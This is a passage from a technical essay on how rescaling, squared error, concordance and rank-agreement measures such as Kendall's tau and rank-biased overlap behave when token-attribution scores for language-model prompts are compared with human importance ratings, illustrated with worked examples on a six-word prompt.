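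Whether rescaling is fair to Q depends on the purpose of the comparison. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, takes absolute values and then applies min-max scaling, so that its metrics reflect where the relevance lies rather than differences in scale. That is reasonable if a method's units are arbitrary, as they usually are. But if someone wants to read the scores directly as ratings, P's small numbers are a fault that rescaling hides.

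Scaling attribution scores to sum to one only works if the researcher scales the human values the same way. If the human values are left unscaled, P and Q have errors of 0.400 and 0.407, which mostly reflect the difference in units. Negative scores can also make the sum very small, and dividing by it then inflates the scores. For example, two tokens with scores of 0.5 and −0.4 would become 5 and −4.

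*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) standardises each explanation using its own mean and standard deviation. Binder and colleagues object to this kind of scaling because, for the methods they consider, a score of zero means that a feature contributed nothing, while the average score has no special significance. Standardising changes method P's score for "a" from 0 to −1.46, as if the word had lowered the output. Binder and colleagues prefer to divide by the root mean square, which leaves zero unchanged.

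Converting scores to ranks puts evenly spaced differences between words, even where the original scores may not have differed. *Beyond the Hype* (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for the three most important words in each text and gave them 1, 0.66 and 0.33. A radiologist scored words as 1, 0.5 or 0. The radiologist could give two equally decisive words a 1 each, but in the GPT-3.5 ranking one of them would have to get 0.66.

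### How one token can set the scale

Min-max scaling takes its range from only two tokens, the highest and the lowest. Suppose method P gave "autumn" 0.50 instead of 0.25 and its other scores stayed the same. Before scaling, this change would reduce the error from 0.450 to 0.388, because the new score is closer to the annotators' 1.0. After scaling, it would halve the other words' values and raise the error from 0.041 to 0.220. P would then have a larger error than Q, even though its rank order would still match the annotators'.

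Binder and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect this instability. As a sample grows, its average stabilizes, but its maximum may keep increasing, as it does without limit for draws from a normal distribution. If attribution scores behave similarly, longer prompts will tend to have more extreme top scores, and min-max scaling will push the rest of their tokens closer to 0. The root mean square is less sensitive because every token contributes to it, though a single extreme score still has a large effect in a short prompt.

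### Stop words, punctuation and hidden tokens

Researchers often leave out stop words, and the error can depend on whether they do this before or after rescaling. In the autumn-poem prompt, dropping "a" and "about" after min-max scaling leaves method P with an error of 0, because its other four scores match the reference exactly. If the researcher drops the two words first and then rescales only the attribution scores, "Write" becomes the lowest-scoring word and goes to 0, although the annotators gave it 0.4. P's error is then 0.249. Rescaling the four human values as well would bring the error back to 0.

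Keeping stop words tends to help any method that gives them low scores, at least if the annotators also scored them low. Chiang and Lee found that how often annotators mark stop words depends on the instructions. In film reviews, stop words made up 10% of the marked words when annotators judged whether removing a word would lower their confidence, and 28% when they had seen example annotations that marked whole phrases.

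Punctuation is harder to handle because a model may depend on it while annotators have no opinion about it. A researcher can drop its scores or add them to a neighbouring word, but adding them makes that word look more influential than it was.

Annotators don't see some tokens. Chat models usually receive a prompt inside a template, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and often a system message with general instructions. *DePass* includes a marker for the start of the text among its scored tokens. If method P gave such a marker a score of 1.0, min-max scaling over all the tokens would leave the six words' scores unchanged. After the researcher removed the unrated marker, P's error would again be 0.450. It is safer to remove unrated tokens before scaling and to report their share of the total score.

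### One prompt at a time or the whole dataset

Researchers can apply min-max scaling to each prompt separately or use one minimum and maximum for the whole dataset. Scaling by prompt always gives the top token a 1, even if the response barely depends on any of the prompt's words. Scaling over the dataset preserves these differences between prompts, but an extreme score in one prompt changes the scaled scores in all the others. If method P's highest score in the dataset were 0.50, its error on the autumn-poem prompt would be 0.300. Q's would still be 0.173, provided its scores also ran from 0 to 1 over the dataset.

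Whether to scale by prompt should depend on the format of the human values. A ranking always puts some word first, even in a trivial text, so scaling by prompt is consistent with it. Kafle and Huenerfauth's bands are supposed to mean the same in every turn, so every word in a turn that contains only "um, yeah" could have a low score, but scaling by prompt would still give one of them a 1.

Rescaling does not always change which method ranks best. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) adjusts a measure of faithfulness for its lower and upper limits, which vary with the model and the input. This adjustment substantially changed the ranking of models but largely preserved the ranking of attribution methods within each model. Methods that explain the same model's output for the same input share the same limits, whereas min-max scaling uses a separate range for each of P and Q and can therefore reverse their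 order.

### What three prompt-attribution papers report

Horovicz and Goldshmidt say they normalise TokenSHAP's scores but give no formula. This makes some of their results hard to interpret, such as the average gap of 0.033 between original and inserted words. That gap is large if the scores in a 20-token prompt add up to 1, because the average score is then 0.05, but small if the scores are scaled to run from 0 to 1.

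A version of the TokenSHAP code on Hugging Face applies min-max scaling to each prompt's scores and gives every token 0.5 if all the scores are equal. Someone adapted this version to classify financial news, so it may not match the code behind the paper. The paper uses a blue-to-red colour scheme to distinguish negative from positive scores. This version uses the same scheme after min-max scaling, so the middle colour marks the point halfway between the lowest and highest scores, which may not be zero. The functions that return the scores store them by the token's text, so if a word appears twice, they keep only its last score.

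Dong and colleagues are clear that PromptExp adds token scores to get scores for words, sentences or larger parts of a prompt. One version of the method applies Integrated Gradients at several steps of the response, drops the scores of tokens the model has already generated, and rescales the rest. The paper gives no formula for the rescaling, but its worked example is consistent with dividing by the sum: "info" goes from 0.16 to 0.19, as it would if the prompt's tokens added up to 0.86. (They only do so if the score for "team" is 0.10 and the printed 0.25 is a mistake.)

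The versions of PromptExp that mask tokens don't rescale their scores. One of them averages the change in the log-probability of the response's tokens. Dong and colleagues call this an absolute change, but their formula keeps the sign. Another subtracts a similarity from 1, so its scores can't exceed 2. A researcher would have to put the scores on the same scale before comparing these versions by squared error.

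*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) calculates importance from fixed word embeddings without running a language model. It removes each token from the sum of a prompt's embeddings, measures the change in three ways, and multiplies the three results. The paper does not rescale the product, and it leaves the formula for one measure partly open, noting that the exact form varies by implementation. In its main example, the scores run from 0.0018 for "The" to 10.60 for "AI". The paper describes scores above 0.5 as high and those from 0.2 to 0.5 as medium, but it calls "natural", which scores 1.06, moderately important.

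They also train a second model to predict each token's percentile rank within its prompt, which would give quite different values in a comparison with human ratings. For example, "system" has a score of 3.01, the fourth of the seven words. Min-max scaling converts this to 0.28, while ranks spaced evenly from 0 to 1 give 0.5. If an annotator had rated "system" at 0.5, the error would be 0.22 with min-max scaling and zero with ranks.

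## What squared error rewards and penalises

RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE). For $n$ words with attribution scores $x_i$ and human importance values $y_i$, the formulas are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - y_i)^2 \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

Taking the root puts the error back in the units of the ratings. For the autumn-poem prompt, with no rescaling, the calculation looks like this:

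| Word | Reference | P's difference | Squared | Q's difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.4 | −0.30 | 0.0900 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| short | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.2025 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| poem | 0.8 | −0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| about | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.0025 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| autumn | 1.0 | −0.75 | 0.5625 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Mean (MSE) | | | 0.203 | | 0.030 |

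The square roots are 0.450 for P and 0.173 for Q. P is never too high, while Q is too high on three words and too low on the other three.

According to Pandit and Schuller's *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient* (2019), Carl Friedrich Gauss proposed squared error as a measure of inaccuracy, admitting that the choice was arbitrary but defending it as simple and convenient. Squared error is convenient partly because it splits exactly into parts with different causes.

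### Three sources of error

The average of any set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. Applied to the differences $x_i - y_i$, this gives

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2r s_x s_y$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the mean attribution score and the mean human value, $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations (dividing by $n$), and $r$ is the Pearson correlation between them. Since $s_x^2 + s_y^2$ equals $(s_x - s_y)^2 + 2s_x s_y$, the formula can also be written as

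$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x}-\bar{y})^2 + (s_x - s_y)^2 + 2 s_x s_y (1-r)$$

The first term is the error from scores that are too high or too low on average. The second comes from scores that are more or less spread out than the ratings, and the third from scores that rise and fall in a different pattern from the ratings.

| Scores | Means | Spreads | Pattern | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.0003 | 0.203 | 0.450 |
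| P after min-max scaling | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 | 0.0017 | 0.041 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.173 |

Nearly all of P's error comes from scale, since its correlation with the reference is 0.995. Q's six scores are the annotators' six values in a different order, so the means and standard deviations are identical and all of Q's error is in the third term.

P's third term rose after scaling, although its correlation did not change, because the term is multiplied by the method's own spread. A method with very small scores can therefore have a bad pattern and receive only a small penalty for it, so $r$ itself is a better measure of how good the pattern is.

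Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, use this split to explain results from neural networks trained to predict numbers. Across eight datasets, the correlation stopped improving before the squared error did. A network can lower its squared error by adjusting the mean and spread of its predictions, which doesn't affect the correlation. Similarly, when a researcher tunes an attribution method against human ratings, the RMSE might fall steadily while the method gets no better at telling important words from unimportant ones.

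### Answers that contain no information

A method that gave all six words the reference's mean, 0.483, would have an MSE equal to the reference's variance, 0.128, and an RMSE of 0.358. That is better than P's RMSE of 0.450, even though P puts the words in exactly the right order and a constant score doesn't order them at all. The constant doesn't have to match the annotators' mean, because giving every word 0.5 also produces an RMSE of 0.358.

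Even a method whose scores have the same mean and spread as the ratings can have a higher MSE than a constant. The first two terms vanish, leaving an MSE of $2s_y^2(1-r)$, which is below the constant's $s_y^2$ only if the correlation is above 0.5. Real correlations can be lower. In *Using BERT Embeddings to Model Word Importance in Conversational Transcripts*, Amin, Hassan and colleagues (2022) scored words in the telephone conversations that Kafle and Huenerfauth had annotated. They averaged the numbers in each word's embedding and normalised the results within each sentence to run from 0 to 1. The correlation with the human scores was 0.41 for embeddings from BERT, an early language model, and 0.30 for word2vec, an older kind of embedding. These scores describe the words and do not explain any model's output. Even if rescaled to the annotators' mean and spread, the BERT scores would have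 an RMSE about 9% higher than a constant's.

When most words have human ratings near zero, a method can get a low squared error by giving every word a zero. In the film reviews from *ERASER*, the original highlights covered 7.45% of the text. If highlighted words count as 1 and all others as 0, an all-zero answer has an RMSE of about 0.27. A method that gave every highlighted word a 1 and every other word 0.3 would separate the two groups perfectly but have a higher RMSE of 0.29. The all-zero answer would have an RMSE of about 0.44 against the exhaustive highlights, because those annotators marked more of the text (19.10%, in a smaller set of reviews).

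Pandit and Schuller's complaint that MSE means little without a comparison to the size of the measurements therefore applies here. One remedy is to report the share of the constant's squared error that a method removes:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_y^2}$$

This score is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a constant baseline that gives every token the mean human rating, and negative for anything worse than that baseline. On the autumn-poem prompt, it is −0.58 for P, 0.77 for Q, and 0.99 for P after min-max scaling. A paper that reports only RMSE should at least also give the baseline's RMSE.

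### Longer prompts have smaller errors

Scaling both sets of values to sum to one creates a further difficulty, because the values in a long prompt have to be small and so do the differences between them. Suppose that, according to the annotators, one token out of $n$ has all the importance, and a method gives every token $1/n$. The method is wrong by $1 - 1/n$ on one token and by $1/n$ on the others, so

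$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 + (n-1)\frac{1}{n^2}\right] = \frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

The table compares this uniform answer with a method that puts all the importance on the wrong token, which has an MSE of $2/n$.

| Tokens in the prompt | RMSE, uniform answer | RMSE, everything on the wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.141 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.045 |

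A completely wrong attribution for a 100-token prompt has less than half the error of a uniform attribution for a 10-token prompt. An RMSE of 0.05 could therefore be excellent or terrible depending on prompt length, and figures from studies with prompts of different lengths can't be compared directly. Even within one study, keeping the stop words or splitting words into more tokens makes every method look more accurate.

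Dividing by the uniform answer's RMSE removes most of this effect. The completely wrong answer then scores 1.49 at 10 tokens and 1.42 at 100. For the six-word autumn-poem prompt, where the uniform answer's RMSE is 0.123, P's error of 0.015 becomes 0.12 and Q's error of 0.060 becomes 0.49.

Ratings like Kafle and Huenerfauth's, where several words can score 0.9, do not shrink in this way. Long texts may still have lower errors if a greater share of their words are unimportant.

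### Large misses and cautious scores

Squaring gives large differences much more weight than small ones. "Autumn" and "poem" account for 63% of P's total absolute difference from the reference but 76% of its squared error. A method that is exactly right on five of six words and 0.6 off on the other has an RMSE of 0.245. If it were 0.2 off on all six, its total absolute difference would be twice as large, but its RMSE would be lower, at 0.200.

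Amin and colleagues print three sample words that show how extreme this can be:

| Word | Annotator | BERT | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunday | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| noise | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| plan | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

The BERT scores are close to the human ratings for "noise" and "plan" but differ by 0.50 for "sunday", which accounts for 97% of their squared error. Amin and colleagues mention that "sunday" was someone's whole reply to a question, so it is an unusual case.

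Whether this weighting is sensible depends on how people will use the scores. If one important word with a low score would badly mislead an auditor, heavy penalties for large misses are reasonable. They are less reasonable if the large miss is on a word whose importance really differs between the model and the annotators, like the name in the legal-advice example, because that word alone could decide which method looks best.

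Squaring also rewards caution. Suppose a method has narrowed the important word down to two candidates, one rated 1 by the annotators and the other 0. If it picks one at random and gives it a 1 and the other a 0, its MSE over the two words is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it gives both words 0.5, its MSE is always 0.25. With absolute differences, both strategies would average 0.5.

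*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a forecast's expected squared error is the average squared distance between the forecast and the mean outcome given the available information, plus random variation that no forecast could anticipate. Predicting that mean therefore minimises the expected squared error. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the best forecast is 0.5, even though the outcome is never 0.5.

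By the earlier split, a method with correlation $r$ has the lowest MSE when its scores have the annotators' mean and $r$ times their spread. Its MSE is then $s_y^2(1-r^2)$. The BERT scores have a correlation of 0.41, so rescaling them to the annotators' mean and 41% of the annotators' spread would bring their RMSE from 9% above the constant's to 9% below it, without changing the order of the words.

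This makes sense for a system meant to predict ratings, but an attribution method is meant to describe a model. If a response depended almost entirely on one token, the method should give that token nearly all the weight, even though a method that spread the weight more evenly might have a lower RMSE against people's ratings.

### Pooling tokens or averaging prompts

With more than one prompt, a researcher can pool all the tokens and calculate one RMSE, or calculate an RMSE for each prompt and average them. Suppose a dataset has one prompt of 6 words and another of 94. One method has an RMSE of 0.33 on the short prompt and 0.05 on the long one, and a second method has 0.20 on both.

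| How the errors are combined | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all 100 words | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Average the two RMSEs | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Average the two MSEs, then take the root | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Pooling counts every word equally, so the long prompt largely determines the score. The other two rows count the prompts equally but rank the methods differently, because a large error on one prompt has more influence on the average MSE than on the average RMSE. RMSE and MSE can therefore produce different rankings when they are averaged over prompts. *Forecast Collapse* says they always rank systems identically, since taking a square root never changes which of two numbers is larger, but this holds only for a single set of errors.

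Pooling also rewards a method for identifying which prompts contain important words. Suppose annotators rate nearly every word of a medical question above 0.6 and nearly every word of some small talk below 0.2. A method could achieve a low pooled error by giving each word its prompt's average rating, without distinguishing between any two words in the same prompt. If the scores are meant to pick out words within a prompt, the fair baseline is each prompt's mean rating, which is harder to beat than one constant for the whole dataset.

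### Lin's concordance coefficient

The concordance correlation coefficient, which Kafle and Huenerfauth used to measure agreement between annotators, can also compare a method with the reference. It is often called Lin's coefficient, after the statistician who proposed it in 1989. Pandit and Schuller show that the formula given earlier equals the ordinary correlation multiplied by a factor that penalises differences in scale and mean. The factor is 1 if the means and standard deviations match and smaller otherwise. For P it is 0.23, which lowers a correlation of 0.995 to a concordance of 0.23. For Q it is 1, so the correlation and the concordance are both 0.88. Like RMSE, concordance ranks Q above P on the unscaled scores. The two measures differ on the constant, which gets a concordance of 0 because it does not vary with the ratings.

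Pandit and Schuller derive an exact link between concordance and MSE:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\text{MSE}}{2\,r s_x s_y}}$$

The covariance, $r s_x s_y$, can differ between two methods, so the method with the lower MSE can also have the lower concordance. On the autumn-poem prompt, an RMSE of 0.450 is compatible with any concordance from −0.49 to 0.74.

Concordance favours more widely spread scores over less spread ones with the same RMSE. Moving each of the annotators' own values to 1.48 times its distance from their mean gives an RMSE of 0.173, the same as Q's, and so does moving each to 0.52 times that distance. But the stretched values have a concordance of 0.93 and the shrunken ones 0.81. A researcher who worries that RMSE rewards hedging could report concordance as well. Pandit and Schuller note that a series of competitions in recognising emotion from sound and video chose winners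 by RMSE in its early years and by concordance later.

### A case where the measures disagree

This disagreement appears in the results of the two neural networks that Kafle and Huenerfauth trained to predict ratings rather than to explain a model. The table adds concordance to the two measures given earlier.

| Network | RMS error | F-score | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses one of six bands | 0.154 | 0.60 | 0.839 |
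| Produces a continuous number | 0.120 | 0.519 | 0.826 |

The band network does better on both concordance and F-score, but the continuous network has the lower RMS error. Much of this disagreement comes from how the networks were trained. Kafle and Huenerfauth trained the continuous network to minimise squared error, so it should do well on RMS error. The band network treated the six bands as unordered labels, so its training did not count choosing a neighbouring band as a smaller mistake than choosing one at the other end of the scale.

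The F-score does not measure distance either. If an annotator gave a word 0.68 and a network predicted 0.72, the squared error would be tiny, but the two numbers fall in different bands, so the prediction counts as wrong. The continuous network often missed by one band in this way. The F-score is also an average over the bands, so a band with few words counts as much as a common one. Both networks did worse on words with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 than on the rest.

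The gap in concordance is only 0.013, which may not mean much, but it is surprising given how far apart the RMS errors are. If the concordance and RMS error figures describe the same predictions, Pandit and Schuller's formula implies that the band network's covariance with the annotators was about 1.8 times the continuous network's. Since no correlation can exceed 1, a better correlation could explain only part of this, and the band network's predictions must have been at least 1.5 times as spread out. That fits with squared error having led the continuous network to keep its predictions within a narrower range. The calculation is approximate because the RMS errors and F-scores are averages over five configurations, and Kafle and Huenerfauth do not explain how they converted bands into numbers.

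They don't give the error of a constant prediction either. Always predicting the mean would have an RMS error equal to the standard deviation of the annotators' scores, which is between about 0.18 and 0.25 by the same formula. Both networks have a lower error, but the band network's, at 0.154, might be only about 16% lower.

Amin and colleagues later trained simpler classifiers on the same six bands and reported much larger errors:

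| Classifier | RMSE | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Linear support vector | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 1.29 | 0.10 |

These errors are not comparable with 0.120 and 0.154. An RMSE of 1.29 is impossible when both sets of values lie between 0 and 1, so the errors must be measured in bands, numbered 1 to 6. Most bands are 0.2 wide, so an error of 0.92 bands would be somewhat less than 0.2 on the original scale. The second and third classifiers have almost the same RMSE, although one has twice the F-score of the other. A classifier that avoids large errors by mostly choosing common bands near the middle of the ratings could produce this result.

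### Squared error in research on prompt attribution

A limited search found no study that reports RMSE between a prompt-attribution method's scores and annotators' ratings. Several papers on token importance use no ratings. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate their scores with worked examples, and the checklist in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* states that the research involved no crowdsourcing or human subjects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tests methods on the model instead, for instance by removing the five highest-scoring parts of the input and measuring how far the log-probability of the output drops. *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, which describes a prompt-attribution library, says that accuracy is hard to benchmark because the developers have no ground truth.

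Human judgments, where they exist, are often yes-or-no labels. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a framework for comparing explanation methods, measures plausibility against highlighted text using two F-scores and the area under a precision-recall curve. That area depends on whether highlighted words score higher than the rest, not on the size of the scores. For *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), the four authors labelled 1,971 tokens from machine-generated prompts as intuitively important or not for the model's continuation.

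One could calculate an RMSE against such labels by counting "important" as 1 and "unimportant" as 0. But by the rule about forecasts, the best score for a token would then be the probability that an annotator labels it important, regardless of how important it is.

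## What rank agreement rewards and penalises

Rank measures compare the order of the words and ignore the sizes of the scores. Papers call the result rank agreement, rank alignment or rank correlation, but each name can refer to more than one formula. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) uses "rank agreement" for the share of top words that two explanations put in the same position. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses "rank correlation" for Spearman's coefficient and "pairwise rank agreement" for whether each pair of features comes in the same order. Nguyen's *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) compares rankings of prompt tokens by Spearman's coefficient and by the overlap of their top five. *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* (2020) uses "importance alignment"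 for a correlation between how much each token pushes a model's prediction and how much annotators expect it to.

On the autumn-poem prompt, method P ranks the tokens in the same order as the annotators and scores 1 on every measure in the table. Method Q's score depends heavily on which formula is used.

| Measure | Q |
|---|---|
| Share of the top three words in exactly the same position | 0 |
| Average overlap to depth three | 0.56 |
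| Kendall's tau | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top three words | 0.67 |
| Share of pairs in the same order | 0.80 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.83 |
| Rank-biased overlap, with p = 0.95 | 0.93 |

Q's three swaps put every word only one place away from its correct position. Readers can therefore learn very little from a rank agreement of 0.6 if the paper doesn't give the formula.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

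Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation between two sets of ranks. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a word's two ranks and $n$ is the number of words. Every difference is 1 for Q, so rho is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Because the formula squares the differences, one word that moves a long way lowers rho more than several words that each move a little.

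Kendall's tau counts pairs of words. A pair is concordant if both rankings put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Six words make 15 pairs. Q orders 12 correctly and 3 incorrectly, so tau is 9/15, or 0.60. If a method moved "autumn" from first place to last and kept the other five words in order, tau would be 0.33 and rho would be 0.14.

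Neither coefficient changes when a researcher rescales the scores without changing their order, so P's small numbers no longer matter. The treatment of negative scores and word pieces still matters, because it can change the order. A method that gives every word the same score has no rank correlation, although it did better than P on squared error.

### Small gaps count as much as large ones

If a method gives every word a score of 0.5 plus a tiny random amount, the random amounts determine the whole ranking, and rho and tau treat it like any other ranking.

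The next table shows how much each of Q's three swaps would lower the agreement score if it were the only mistake. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) appears with two settings of its parameter *p*, which controls how much weight goes to the top of the list.

| Swapped words | Gap in the reference | Rho | Tau | Average overlap, depth three | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "autumn" and "poem" | 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
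| "short" and "Write" | 0.2 | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.111 | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| "about" and "a" | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

Rho and tau penalise swapping "about" and "a" as much as putting the wrong word first, even if the annotators rated "about" and "a" only 0.001 apart. In a long prompt with many unimportant words, most pairs may be unimportant words with nearly equal ratings.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, give an invented example in which two methods score the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". One gives "great" 1.00 and the other 0.80. The other six words all score between 0.01 and 0.06, but in opposite orders. Kendall's tau is −0.43, although both methods identify the same word as decisive. The Pearson correlation of the scores is 0.99, and Jukić and colleagues argue that researchers should use Pearson correlation instead.

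Jukić and colleagues also compared pairs of attribution methods on two neural networks and four datasets. Pearson's coefficient was consistently higher than tau, except for one pair of methods that agreed perfectly on one of the networks. The researchers think this is because tau penalises small differences between words of similar importance.

Pearson's coefficient and Kendall's tau differ partly because they have different scales. When two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, tau is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, which is less than *r* when *r* is between 0 and 1. In one comparison, Pearson's coefficient was 0.45 and tau was 0.31, close to the 0.30 the formula gives. In another, on film reviews, Pearson's coefficient was 0.94 and tau was 0.68, while the formula gives 0.78. Only the second result suggests that small gaps between scores, or some other departure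 from the normal distribution, lowered tau.

Pearson's coefficient has the opposite weakness, because it can depend heavily on one extreme score. In the Rashomon sentence, the 0.99 comes entirely from "great", and without that word the correlation would be −1. The coefficient is therefore of little help to an auditor who needs to know which of several moderately important words mattered more. Measures that give more weight to the top of the list are a compromise. They penalise disorder among unimportant words less, and the size of one score does not decide the result.

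### Ties, unranked words and lists of different length

Highlights and short rankings leave many words tied. Attribution scores can also tie, for instance after a researcher clips negative scores to zero.

A tie can mean that two words are equally important or that nobody knows which is more important. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians usually take the second view, and that Kendall's coefficient has two versions based on it. Tau-a is the average value of tau over every way of breaking the ties, and suits comparisons with a reference. Tau-b measures agreement between two rankings when neither is the reference, and corrects for the information that ties remove. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) writes it as

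$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

where $T_x$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking and $T_y$ the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both drop out.

Suppose the reference for the autumn-poem prompt listed only "autumn", "poem" and "short", leaving the other three words tied. Method P puts 12 pairs in the right order and none in the wrong order, but the reference has no order for the remaining three pairs. Tau-a is 12/15, or 0.80, and tau-b is 0.89, even though P contradicts nothing in the reference. If the researcher also cut P's ranking to its top three words, tau-b would rise to 1 but tau-a would stay at 0.80. Every method with a full ranking has the same maximum score on each measure, so the ties don't favour one method over another, but readers might mistake 0.80 for imperfect agreement.

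For Spearman's rho, tied words are usually each given the average of the ranks they occupy. The three unlisted words would each get rank 5, the average of 4, 5 and 6, and P's rho would be 0.94.

| Measure | Tied words | Unranked words | Lists of different length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | Share an average rank | Need a rank, usually a shared last place | Need filling out to the same words |
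| Kendall's tau | Count for neither order | Need a rank, usually a shared last place | Need filling out to the same words |
| Top-*k* overlap | Need a tie-break at the cut-off | Count as outside the top *k* | Cut to *k* words |
| Average overlap | Need a tie-break at every depth | Count as outside the list | Cut to the same depth |
| RBO | Have three conventions | Need no rank | Extrapolate from the words listed |

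Top-*k* overlap is the number of words that two top-*k* lists share, divided by *k*. Researchers need to choose *k* and a rule for ties at the cut-off. *Learning to Explain* sets *k* to the average number of words that annotators marked in the dataset, which is 3 for one collection of film-review sentences and 9 for *HateXplain*. If annotators marked only four words in a *HateXplain* post, at least five of a method's nine selected words count as wrong. When several tokens tie for the last place, the earliest one in the text gets it. This rule helps a method that produces many ties if the important words tend to come early in the texts.

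Tie-breaking causes more trouble when a researcher applies the same arbitrary rule to both lists, because tied items then appear in the same order in both. Corsi and Urbano studied search results, where about a quarter of documents tied with another, and found that sorting ties by document identifier inflated RBO for this reason. Sorting tied words by their position in the prompt would have the same effect.

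RBO has three conventions for ties. The first gives all tied words the highest rank in their group, the second averages over every possible order of the tied words, and the third applies a correction like the one in tau-b. For method P against the three-word list, with *p* = 0.9, they give 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. The differences are small because the ties are at the bottom of the list. The choice of convention matters more for highlights, which have ties at the top.

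Highlights can also be left as an unranked set. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) describes rank-biased precision, which compares a ranking with a set. It gives rank 1 a weight of 1 − *p*, multiplies the weight by *p* at each later rank, and adds up the weights of the ranks that hold words from the set. If annotators highlighted "short", "poem" and "autumn" and *p* is 0.5, P scores 0.875, the highest possible with three highlighted words. Q scores 0.8125 because it has "short" in fourth place. Any order of the three words within the first three places gives the same score.

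### Rank-biased overlap and its persistence parameter

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or share only some items, such as two search engines' results for the same query.

Like average overlap, RBO starts from the agreement at each depth. The agreement at depth *d*, written $A_d$, is the number of words that appear in the first *d* places of both lists, divided by *d*. For Q against the reference, it is 0 at depth one, 1 at depth two and ⅔ at depth three, which average to 0.56. RBO continues down the lists with decreasing weights:

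$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1} A_d$$

RBO is the expected agreement between the two lists at the place where a hypothetical reader, going down both together, stops. After each place, the reader continues with probability *p*, called the persistence. The reader stops on average at place 1/(1 − *p*), which is place 20 when *p* = 0.95.

Real lists end, so researchers usually report an extrapolated score, which assumes that agreement stays at its last observed value. For two lists of *k* words, it is

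$$\text{RBO}_{\text{EXT}} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1} A_d + p^k A_k$$

Joshi and colleagues use this version with *p* = 0.95 on lists of at most 20 words. In short lists, that setting puts little emphasis on the first few places. Agreement at depth one gets 5% of the weight. Agreement at the full depth, which doesn't depend on how the words are ranked, gets $p^{k-1}$ for a list of $k$ words, which is 38% for 20 words and 81% for five.

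Rank order can have little effect on RBO. In their GPS review example, a method that returned the five listed words in reverse order would have an RBO of 0.86, but 0.15 with *p* = 0.5.

The next table gives RBO for method Q at several settings. "Random order" is the average RBO of a random ranking of the six words. The last column gives the extrapolated score when Q and the reference each list only their top three words, along with the lowest and highest scores the missing words could produce.

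| *p* | Average stopping place | Q, all six words | Random order | Q, top three words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.42 (0.39 to 0.46) |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.59 (0.40 to 0.76) |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.63 (0.31 to 0.87) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.65 (0.22 to 0.93) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.66 (0.07 to 0.99) |

At high values of *p*, RBO barely distinguishes Q from a random order, since any two rankings of the same six words agree completely by depth six. When the lists stop at three words, the range of possible scores at *p* = 0.95 is so wide that the extrapolated score is mostly an assumption. For lists of three to six words, a value such as 0.5 or 0.8 is more sensible. Researchers who rely on a default may not notice the problem. PyTerrier, a tool for search experiments, sets *p* to 0.99 by default, according to its documentation page *Rank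 Biased Overlap (RBO)*.

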